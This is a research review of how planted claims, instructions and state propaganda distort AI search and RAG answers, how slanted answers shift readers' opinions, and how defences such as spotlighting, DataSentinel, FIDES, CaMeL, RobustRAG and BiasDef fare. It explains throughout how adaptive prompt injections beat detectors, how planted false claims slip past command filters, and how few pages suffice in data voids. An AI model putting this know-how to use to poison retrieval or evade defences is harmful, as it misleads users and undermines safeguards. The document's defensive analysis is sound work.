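The sources available to AI tools also vary by language. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten pro-China false claims. The tools repeated the claims in 33% of answers to ordinary prompts in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the different sources and systems the tools rely on in each language. Alyukov and colleagues and NPR tested only in English, so their results may not hold for other languages.

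#### The results from 2026

Marchl and colleagues reported that Claude had become more vulnerable. It repeated pro-Kremlin claims for 3 of 20 ordinary prompts and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time, whereas in seven earlier audits it had cited such media for 4% of similar prompts. By then the Pravda network had grown to nearly 300 sites, which published 6.3 million articles in 2025. But the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 failures in 20 prompts is about 3% to 38%, so the increase could easily be chance. The uncertainty is even greater because the 20 prompts covered only ten claims.

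NewsGuard's broader audits do not show a clear trend either. Mezha reports that the average failure rate rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. Sadeghi attributes the rise to chatbots starting to search the web instead of declining to answer. A chatbot that stops refusing can give both more false answers and more correct ones, so the failure rate alone does not show whether it has become less reliable. The false claims tested also changed between audits.

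NPR's July 2026 test is more informative because it compared AI answers with ordinary search. NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions each, two about each false claim. On average, they debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a first page of search results as a failure only if its only relevant links repeated the claim. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

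The AI summaries above search results did worse. They debunked most of the claims overall but failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the claims, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures still gave useful context and links.

Ordinary search is not a clean baseline, since its results contain the same propaganda, but comparing the AI tools with it shows whether people would have been better informed without the AI. For these questions, people would generally have been better informed without the summaries, but not without the chatbots.

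NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim than in answers that succeeded. Those sources may have misled the chatbot, but the obscurity of some claims could also explain the pattern, because obscure claims are harder to debunk and have fewer reliable pages to cite.

Some of the mixed answers contained a warning that readers could easily miss. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video with the magazine's branding. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

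## What distorted answers do to readers

Meta AI put its doubts in the sixth paragraph of its answer, and how much that matters depends on what readers do with such an answer. Counting distorted answers doesn't show this, so researchers have run experiments with people. In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote or arranged the slanted material themselves.

### Slanted search results and votes

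The usual baseline for effects on readers predates AI search. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) tested whether the order of search results could change votes. Epstein (2023) included the full paper in testimony to the US Senate.

In the largest US experiment, 2,100 people read about two Australian politicians they hardly knew, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on an imitation search engine and chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw those favouring Gillard at the top, another saw those favouring Abbott, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. The researchers put one opposing page in third place to disguise the slant, and 91% of the people with slanted results showed no sign of noticing it.

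Epstein and Robertson reported a "vote manipulation power" (VMP) of 37.1%. If *x* people in the slanted groups chose the favoured candidate before searching and *x*′ did so afterwards, then

VMP = (*x*′ − *x*) ÷ *x*.

Here *x* was 701 and *x*′ was 961. The figure is a relative increase in votes, not the share of people who changed their minds. The net change was 260 people out of 1,400, or 18.6%.

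Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds the gains of both candidates together, although a real manipulator would favour only one. She also notes that the gains were uneven (25% of the group for Gillard, 13% for Abbott) and that 6% of the control group moved to Gillard without any slant. Subtracting the control group's movement makes the two effects almost equal, at 18.3 and 18.9 percentage points. The shift therefore looks real, but about half the size of the headline figure.

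It was much smaller in a real campaign. During India's 2014 election, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters, who mostly knew the three main candidates well. The VMP was 10.6%, a net gain of 77 votes, and Zweig puts the effect at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. She traces the "20% or more" in the paper's abstract to a recalculation that left out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The often-quoted 80% comes from moderate Republicans in the US experiment, one of many subgroups that the researchers examined. (Zweig mistakenly places it in India.)

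Epstein worried mainly that a search company might slant its own results, though he admitted there is no evidence that any company has tried, according to Communications of the ACM. People outside the company can also try to slant results by planting text.

### One answer instead of a list

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, extended the method to single answers. In two experiments, some participants saw a box above the search results with text saying that one candidate was the better choice. In a third experiment, participants asked a simulated voice assistant questions about a different Australian election.

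| What the participants received | People in the slanted groups | VMP |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted list | 208 | 44.1% |
| Slanted list with a matching answer box | 213 | 48.7% |
| Balanced list with a slanted answer box | 119 | 38.6% |
| One slanted spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% |
| Four slanted spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% |
| Six slanted spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% |

Adding a box to a list with the same slant made no significant difference (*p* = 0.34). A box above a balanced list moved votes almost as much as a slanted list had, though the two effects were measured in separate experiments. The box barely changed how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Some participants may simply have followed the only recommendation on the page when they had to choose between two candidates they didn't know.

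This only approximates a comparison of a slanted answer with the same slant in a list. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive the same claims in one form or the other, then measure their opinions. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 US adults identical text on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules, presented either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the AI version less, so if AI answers do persuade more than lists, the AI label is probably not the reason. A more likely reason is that an answer selects a few points and puts them first. However, Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

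### Slanted summaries above balanced results

The best evidence on opinions comes from *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,004 US adults an imitation search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Four of the five groups also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries contained only information from the results, so any effect came from what they emphasized.

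On a six-point scale, readers' attitudes moved about 0.4 points toward the view in the summary. The effect was 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) for summaries of benefits and 0.27 for summaries of harms. At a *d* of 0.25, a random person from the benefits group would have a more favourable attitude than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

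People's stated intentions changed less. Harm summaries reduced their intention to eat or drink the product in question, such as raw milk (*d* = 0.21), but the effect of benefit summaries was small enough to be chance (*d* = 0.09). The experiment did not measure purchases or any other actual behaviour.

Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on those who trusted AI more. The researchers asked about knowledge and trust after showing the page, so the page may have affected the answers. Participants could not click on anything, so they could not check the summaries. Goyal and colleagues cite another experiment in which AI summaries of social-media discussions changed readers' impressions of what the majority thought. This could matter even when a reader's own view does not change.

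### Answers that planted documents had distorted

Xu and colleagues told a model which side to take, but someone who plants text has less control over the answer. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), which describes the attack that rewrites documents already in a store, includes a rare test of how readers respond to the resulting answers.

The researchers split 54 college students into two groups of 27. Both groups used a question-answering service for three rounds on each of two topics, but for one group the attack had altered the documents the service drew on. Students then rated their own position on a seven-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

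| Question | Side the attack favoured | Clean documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | For | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Each gap is about one point on the original scale, which is a large effect for three rounds of questions, but the estimates are very uncertain. The section on the user study gives neither a significance test nor the spread of the ratings. If the standard deviation was 0.25, a plausible guess, the 95% confidence interval for the vegetarian question would run from about 0.02 to 0.30. The study also doesn't report the students' opinions beforehand, so some of the gap may have already existed.

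*DiscourseFlip* (2026) describes a similar randomised study of 81 students, who asked a poisoned system about Joe Biden and LeBron James over four rounds each. It concludes that the attack substantially influenced their opinions. The researchers also asked the students whether the answers looked manipulated, and separated those who identified the right topic from those who suspected something else. The distinction matters because a reader who distrusts the wrong part of an answer is no better protected. *FlippedRAG* (2025) reports another user study with two groups of 27, but its sample and design match those of *Topic-FlipRAG* so closely that it may not be independent evidence.

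Few studies use answers that planted text has actually distorted, and these three are small. All of them used test systems, so they don't show how much the same documents would influence readers if they had to compete on the live web.

### How often readers open the sources

A reader who opens the cited pages might notice that an answer is slanted. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people open cited pages, using the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of the adults' 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview.

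| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences in clicking and leaving remained after the researchers controlled for query type and individual habits, but observational data cannot show that the Overviews caused them. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tested for causation in a field experiment. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users, according to PPC Land, and had an extension remove AI Overviews for a random part of the group. They report in ProMarket that an Overview cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%.

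Clicks measure checking only roughly, because people may open a source out of interest or verify a claim somewhere else. Chapekis and colleagues could also match only the first three sources of each Overview, and they collected the Overviews in April, after the searches. Even so, the true rate of checking would have to be many times higher than 1% before citations protected most readers. Those who do click may land on a page that strangers can add to. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the cited sources, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*.

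### Whether citations and warnings make readers more careful

Li and Aral found that people trusted AI answers more when the answers included reference links, and that broken or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. The links encouraged some checking, since people clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but not enough to make them trust bad references less than good ones. Across the AI versions, people who trusted the answers more also spent less time on them.

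Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that marked how confident the model was in each passage. They conclude that it reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design does not quite establish that, because participants saw either low-confidence highlighting alone or a mixture of both, never high-confidence highlighting alone. Even if highlighting does reduce trust generally, it would not necessarily improve readers' judgement, because a reader who becomes equally suspicious of true and false answers gains some protection from the false ones but loses some of the benefit of the true ones.

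Specific warnings have worked better, at least for lists. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the voting experiment with 3,600 people in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election. Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%. A banner saying which candidate the order favoured reduced it to 22.1%, and labelling every result as well reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results, which amounts to removing the slant, eliminated the effect.

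Without a banner, people who noticed the slant moved further toward the favoured candidate than those who did not, possibly because they took the order as a sign of merit. Noticing the slant reduced the effect only when there was a banner. The researchers also cite work by Ludolph and colleagues on vaccine searches, where a general warning about misleading information did little unless clear facts accompanied it.

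An AI search service could give such a specific warning only if it had already detected that its answer was slanted, and in which direction. Correcting the answer would then be better than adding a warning. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, only about a quarter of the answers that used planted pages contained any warning, and a sentence expressing doubt is much less specific than a banner naming the favoured side.

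### Why a change in the text is not a change of opinion

The shift in an answer's stance and the shift in readers' opinions are measured in different units. *Topic-FlipRAG* scored answers as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting. Clean answers to the same question already varied by about 0.24, and the attack raised this to about 0.49, so the attack itself added about 0.25, an eighth of the scale. The students' opinions differed by about a sixth of the scale used to measure them. These fractions don't show that readers moved further than the answers did, because the first averages many topics and the second comes from two.

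Wu and Saxena's polarization score is an even less direct measure of readers' opinions, and they did not check it against readers. An answer with twice the score would not necessarily persuade twice as many people, and a more extreme answer could persuade fewer if it sounds like propaganda. Audits of real services don't measure effects on readers either. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared search systems on 11,000 queries, states that it did not measure users' perceptions or behaviour and calls for controlled studies that do.

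What readers already know also matters. Slanted results produced a net change of 18.6% among Americans choosing between unfamiliar Australian politicians, but only 3.6% among Indian voters choosing between politicians they knew. Planted text about an obscure supplement may therefore affect readers more than an equally slanted answer about a famous politician.

An opinion measured right after reading may also fade before the person votes or buys anything. Few studies follow readers over time. Xu and colleagues asked their questions once, in a session that typically lasted under five minutes. Agarwal and Sen observed people for two weeks, but recorded their searches and clicks rather than their beliefs. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same slant causes increasingly large shifts in opinion, which suggests that one-off experiments could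 understate the influence of an assistant that people consult every day. It does not establish how long the shifts last.

Stance scores can also miss changes that would matter a great deal to a reader. The false date and sum in Gibney's email test are not opinions, so they would barely affect a stance score, but a person who relied on the summary could miss the deadline and pay the wrong amount.

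## Which defences reach distorted content

Planted claims distorted answers about as often as planted instructions in the tests by Zendel and colleagues, so a defence has to handle both.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, sorts defences by the stage at which they act: retrieval, reranking, generation or tracing an attack afterwards. For planted claims, what a defence examines matters more than when it acts, because a filter that checks only for commands can let a claim through even at the right stage.

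| What the defence examines | Effect on a planted instruction | Effect on a planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in the text | Stops many, though attackers who adapt their wording often get through | Finds nothing to stop |
| Actions the system takes | Blocks the action but not a change in the answer | The same |
| Agreement between pages | Limits each planted page to one vote | The same |
| Slant of the retrieved passages | Little, unless the text also takes a side | Removes some one-sided passages, but not neutral-sounding falsehoods |
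| Who could have written the page | Keeps out text from excluded sites | The same |

### Separating and detecting commands

Developers have two main ways to teach a model which text to obey. One, called spotlighting, marks fetched text so the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. The other trains the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything in a web page.

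In its designers' tests, spotlighting cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2%, according to Breitinger and colleagues. The designers warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of twelve published defences in which attackers adapted their wording to each one. The attackers beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, and spotlighting more than 95% of the time. The paper also cites a test in which existing attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o mini, an older model trained with an instruction hierarchy.

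Spotlighting marks retrieved text as data to help a model avoid following instructions in it. A planted review claiming that a scuba centre's safety certificate has lapsed contains no instructions, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have no reason to reject it.

The detection rule of *DataSentinel* (2025) shows exactly where a detector of commands fails. The defender generates a random secret key *k* and writes an instruction *s* that tells a detection model *g* to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows. The defender then adds the incoming text *x* and runs the model. With ‖ for joining two texts, the rule is:

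flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* ‖ *x*).

If *x* contains a planted instruction, the detection model may follow it and fail to repeat the key, which triggers the alarm. A false statement about a certificate contains no instruction to follow, so the model repeats the key and the text passes as clean. A better detection model would pass such text even more reliably.

Some text can be read as either a claim or a command. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a note on a seized device stating that someone has verified a file as irrelevant. A person reads the note as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. The defender can't tell from the wording alone which will happen, and so can't know which countermeasure applies. Detectors may therefore stop a few claims by accident, and an attacker whose instruction is repeatedly blocked can rewrite it as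 a statement.

### Guarding actions

Other defences limit what the system can do if planted text misleads the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FIDES, which labels the user's request as trusted and web pages or incoming emails as untrusted. Anything the system derives from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them, so a result that draws on both the request and a web page is untrusted. Before a consequential tool call, ordinary software checks the labels and allows the call only if the decision to make it is labelled trusted.

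Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. The system works in four steps:

1. The planning model requests the emails. The system stores them under a name, such as "emails 0", without showing their text to the planning model.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise "emails 0".
3. The system stores the summary under another name.
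4. The planning model sends the stored summary to the colleague without having read it.

A planted instruction in an email can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads the email. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. But the second model does read the emails. If one contained a false sum and date like those in Gibney's test, the summary could repeat both, and it would still pass every check and reach the colleague.

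This gap exists because Costa and colleagues treat responses to the user as "inconsequential" and check only tool calls. They note that a developer could extend the checks to responses, but that would not help AI search much. Nearly all AI search answers depend on untrusted pages, so a rule that blocked answers based on untrusted content would block almost all of them.

FIDES can also restrict the second model to answering yes or no, which limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit. This leaves an attacker little room to pass on an instruction. But if the user asks whether a scuba centre is safe, planted text that changes that one bit reverses the answer.

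CaMeL tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags when the agent calls a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its designers explicitly did not aim to stop attacks that only alter text.

#### Whether actions should come first

Narisetty and colleagues defend this priority. They argue that when planted text controls an agent with tools, the damage is a leaked record, a deleted row or a transfer of money, so the problem is one of authorisation. Software can enforce a rule about who may receive money without judging whether what the model read is true. Databases had a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into forms. Trying to recognise malicious queries did not solve it, but fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's text did.

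The results support these defences as far as actions go. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules, on a small open model. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they caution that this was one fairly weak attack. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the planted task, such as forwarding a security code, so a distorted answer alone would not have affected any of these figures.

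People act on an agent's advice. Someone who reads a false amount in a summary and pays it loses as much as if the agent had paid it. Narisetty and colleagues accept this and expect the unprotected channel to grow as agents write more text that people rely on.

Distorted answers can also weaken defences that protect actions. Some tasks require untrusted text to lead to an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email proposes it. CaMeL and similar systems then ask the user to approve the action. Users who rely on the assistant's summary of the email may approve an action because the planted text made it look reasonable. Protecting actions first still makes sense for an agent with access to a bank account, but it doesn't protect users of AI search that only answers questions.

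### Counting votes across pages

A defence can also limit how much any one page contributes to the answer, whatever the page says. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each page separately and then combines the answers. A planted page can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

For a multiple-choice question, combining the answers means counting votes. Suppose that, of ten genuine pages, seven yield the correct answer A, two yield B, and one yields no answer. Each planted page pushes a genuine page out of the top ten and, in the worst case, replaces a vote for A with a vote for B.

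| Planted pages | Genuine votes for A | Genuine votes for B | Genuine lead | Final vote, A to B | Is A guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7–2 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6–3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5–4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4–5 | No |

The guarantee holds when the correct answer's lead among genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages. It covers any planted text, even from an attacker who knows how the defence works. The attacker does best by supporting a wrong answer that some genuine pages already give. Three planted pages supporting a new answer, C, would still lose by four votes to three.

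Most questions don't come with a list of options, and two pages can word the same answer differently. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each page alone, or says that it does not know.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each word at most once per page.
3. It keeps the words whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, this is the smaller of 3 and 0.2*n*, where *n* is the number of pages that gave an answer.
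4. The model answers the question again from the surviving words, without the pages.

If all ten pages give an answer, the threshold is 2. A false word that appears on only one planted page is removed, but one that appears on two planted pages can pass. A higher threshold would stop this, but it would also remove true words that few pages mention.

A second version chooses each word by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words when reading each page, then picking the word with the highest total. Since no probability can exceed 1, a planted page again has limited influence.

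Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version against both kinds of planted text, with one planted page among ten. The table shows the share of 100 questions about current affairs that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, answered correctly.

| System | Nothing planted | Planted instruction | Planted false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 69% | 5% | 16% |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 71% | 72% | 72% |

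RobustRAG did equally well against both attacks, as its design implies. It answered 72% of the questions correctly under these attacks, and for 38% the researchers could guarantee a correct answer whatever a single planted page contained. The defence made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

#### Where voting fails

The guarantee falls to zero when half of the ten pages are planted. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, since even a person could not find the right answer from the pages alone if malicious pages outnumbered useful ones. They expect attackers to control few of the top web search results, because the search engine chooses those results.

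That expectation is reasonable for a well-covered subject but not for a data void. If nine genuine pages don't mention an invented imaging technique, they contribute no votes, and a single planted page decides the answer. The vendor that Liu and colleagues hired for $14 published 13 posts, more than RobustRAG uses to answer a question. To count independent sources instead of pages, a service would have to know who was behind each page.

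Some systems also use the model's own knowledge. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later defence with certified guarantees, describes one called AstuteRAG. AstuteRAG first has the model write down what it already knows, then compares this with the retrieved text, noting the source of each piece of information, and answers from the information it judges most reliable. This could protect a settled fact about vaccines but offers little protection for information about a restaurant that opened last month.

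Voting is also poorly suited to several tasks that planted text distorts. When a model summarises a single email, there are no other sources to outvote the planted text. A research report has to combine facts from different pages, which Xiang and colleagues leave to future work. On a disputed question, a vote would favour the more common view and could drop the minority's arguments.

Breitinger and colleagues found that a model can sometimes catch a false claim by checking the evidence directly, when it is available. They planted a note claiming that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses, with an instruction to record them that way. The model accepted the note because its tools supplied only text. When the researchers let two models view the photographs, one pointed out the contradiction. A shopping assistant cannot check a scuba centre's certificate as easily, though it could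 look for the issuer's records.

### Filtering one-sided passages

BiasDef, Wu and Saxena's filter, deals with passages that may be true but all take the same side. It uses their polarization score, which places a passage between the two sides of a dispute. BiasDef looks for passages that are both slanted and highly relevant, because a planter wants slanted text that the system will retrieve.

The retriever first fetches 20 candidate passages. BiasDef then tries different cut-offs *t* on their relevance. Let *q*_L be the distribution of polarization scores among the passages below the cut-off, and *q*_R the distribution among those above it. The filter picks the *t* that makes the two distributions differ most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

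KL(*q*_L ‖ *q*_R) = Σ *q*_L(*y*) log(*q*_L(*y*) ÷ *q*_R(*y*)), summed over the scores *y*.

The defence discards every passage with a relevance score above the cut-off and gives the model the five most relevant of the rest. This works perfectly in the ideal case, where every planted passage is more relevant than every genuine one and the cut-off falls exactly between the two groups. The divergence is then KL(*p* ‖ *a*), where *p* and *a* are the score distributions of the genuine and planted passages.

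If the cut-off is too low, some genuine passages land above it, and *q*_R becomes a mixture λ*p* + (1 − λ)*a*, with λ between 0 and 1. The divergence is convex, so

KL(*p* ‖ λ*p* + (1 − λ)*a*) ≤ (1 − λ) KL(*p* ‖ *a*),

which is smaller than before. If the cut-off is too high, *q*_L becomes the mixture and the divergence shrinks in the same way. The maximum therefore lies exactly at the boundary, and the filter makes no mistakes.

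Real passages overlap in relevance, and 20 of them give only a rough estimate of two distributions. Even so, BiasDef reduced the average shift in the answers by a factor ranging from 2.5 on Reddit discussions to 8.6 with GPT-4.1 on questions from Wikipedia. The filter removed every planted passage for over 70% of questions. But with five or ten planted passages in the store, about one in five passages that reached the model was planted. The best existing method for reordering results did about as well on that measure, but it lost more of the relevant genuine passages.

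The filter discards passages for every question, so it can remove genuine ones even when nobody is attacking. The share of relevant genuine passages retrieved fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Honest sources can also fit the suspicious pattern. If the most relevant pages about a vaccine are clinical reviews that mostly agree, and the less relevant ones express a mixture of opinions, the filter may remove the reviews.

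Wu and Saxena argue that a planter can't escape the filter without weakening the attack, since milder passages shift the answer less. A planter could do better by matching the genuine passages more closely. They assume the planter can't read the store, but on the open web anyone can run the same search and read the competing pages. The size of the reduction needs independent confirmation, because the filter uses the same score that measures the result. BiasDef also does not address a planted claim with no slant, such as a wrong date.

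### Blocking and screening user-written pages

For deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues tried defences at three points. The bluntest blocked eight user-generated content (UGC) sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. This stops their attack because they planted text only on such pages. To measure the downside, they ran Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without those sites.

| Average per report | All sites | UGC sites blocked |
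|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent did not run more searches to replace the lost pages, so it worked from fewer sources. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss in quality is only 0.04 points. The conclusion could still be right, because the scores may miss some of the loss. Another language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the researchers note that such scores mostly reflect how well the writing model puts a report together. A fluent report with no first-hand accounts could score well. The researchers did not ask people whether the reports answered their questions, and they tested blocking on only one agent.

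A less drastic option is to have a language model screen each snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening everything would add 33% to 61%. They did not test how well the screening would detect planted text. A specially trained classifier would use less compute, but training it would require labelled examples of planted and genuine comments, and no such collection exists. Any screen would also discard some honest recommendations.

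They tested filters that remove text with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. The planted comments were more fluent than the genuine ones, so the usual filter would have removed the wrong text. Reversing the rule would not make it reliable. The best of the three measures would then rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

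The last defence compared finished reports. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each poisoned report was to the clean report on the same question, and how similar clean reports on different questions within a topic were to each other. The poisoned reports were closer to their clean versions (0.86 to 0.89) than the clean reports were to each other (0.72 to 0.80). That baseline is lenient, because reports on different questions should differ more than two reports on the same question. A larger problem is that a deployed service has no clean report to compare with, and if it had one, it could give the user that report instead.

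### Vetting sources, and who pays for it

Search companies can act before any assistant reads a page. Google bans attempts to manipulate its AI answers, and because the ban depends on the content's purpose, as written it covers planted claims as well as instructions. Enforcing it is harder, because a fake review does not reveal why someone wrote it. The ban also covers only responses in Google Search, so it does not apply to other companies' assistants that use a different index. If a search engine demotes a forum thread because of a planted comment, it also buries the honest comments around it.

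Forum moderators can remove a single comment, and the Reddit community about supplements that noticed such attacks changed its moderation in response. How much this helps depends on the community. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Reddit which found that well-organised communities moderate misinformation much more actively, while others keep voting up low-credibility content. They also describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history and went unnoticed for over a decade. They did not measure how long planted comments like theirs would survive.

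Provenance labels, which record where text came from, could help readers judge an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a version in which the label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combining two sources merges their lists. An internal company document might have a short list, but a public Reddit thread's list includes anyone with an account, and so does the list for any answer that uses the thread. A label on each sentence would therefore tell the reader more than one label on the whole answer.

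Labels have to be correct, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the weak point of such systems. They report that FIDES, as deployed, treats data with a missing label as trusted. Even a correct label shows only who could have written the data, not whether it is true. Labels also may not make the model more careful. Bronder found that Claude Opus 5 still repeated a false code when the record was marked as unchecked.

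Excluding user-written pages altogether would mainly harm people whose questions official sources answer badly. STORM repeatedly retrieved 48 different user-written pages for questions about cancelling one company's internet service, but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements. The topics had different numbers of questions, but the difference was too small to explain that gap. Blocking these pages would therefore change little for someone asking about weight loss, while someone trying to leave an internet provider would lose the accounts of customers who had managed it and might be left with the provider's own pages.

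Blocking forums also hurts the people who post on them, because their experience no longer reaches anyone who relies on AI answers. It hurts marketers with money less, because they can pay for articles elsewhere. The Chinese agencies that Beijing Youth Daily investigated already paid for articles on news sites, which a list of blocked forums would not affect, but a customer with a complaint usually has only the forum. If the service keeps the forums, much of the work of removing planted text falls to their moderators, and the harm from whatever they miss falls on the people it misleads.

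## How the distortion can be measured

An AI search company that screens comments or blocks forums needs to know how many distorted answers this prevents. The best-known prompt injection tests can't measure this because they count harmful actions and mostly don't check what the user reads.

### What current tests count

AgentDojo checks whether an agent completed the user's task and, separately, whether the attack succeeded. WASP tests agents that operate a web browser. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and similar benchmarks. Most of the planted text in them instructs the agent to switch to a task the attacker chose. An agent that ignores the instruction but repeats a false price from the same page therefore counts as having resisted the attack. The rate of completed tasks might reveal some of these errors, but it also falls when an agent gets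 stuck, so it can't measure distortion.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark for agents that work in the command line, has the same focus. It contains 56 attacks in five categories, all of which try to trigger actions such as stealing credentials or corrupting files. An agent that only notices or quotes planted text is not counted as compromised. This rule makes sense for the benchmark's purpose, since a careful agent may quote a suspicious instruction to warn its user.

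Developers' own security scores also focus on actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes indirect attacks as malicious instructions that try to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. Astra resisted 99.79% of them in OpenAI's tests. On attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success meant an action such as data theft or an unauthorised payment. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes Gray Swan's scenarios as attempts to cause irreversible harmful actions. OpenAI measures factual errors too, but in conversations that users had flagged, so the results don't show how often planted text causes errors.

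Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection under "agentic safety", with results for coding, computer use and browser use. It uses the same heading for Mythos 5.1. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Yet in one of Bronder's studies, the same model almost always repeated a false code from a record it was supposed to consult. Both results can be right, because the browser test measured whether the model followed an attacker's instructions, while Bronder's measured whether it accepted a false statement.

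#### Partial exceptions

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) uses "contamination" in a narrower sense than content contamination. CounterSteer is a defence that alters a model's internal activity while it reads tool results. Russinovich counts an agent as compromised if it calls a tool of the attacker's choosing or puts the attacker's content into an argument the attacker targeted. "Contamination" means that planted text leaked into some other, legitimate tool call, which Russinovich reports but never counts as compromise. A false date in a summary shown only to the user would not even count as contamination, because no tool call contains it.

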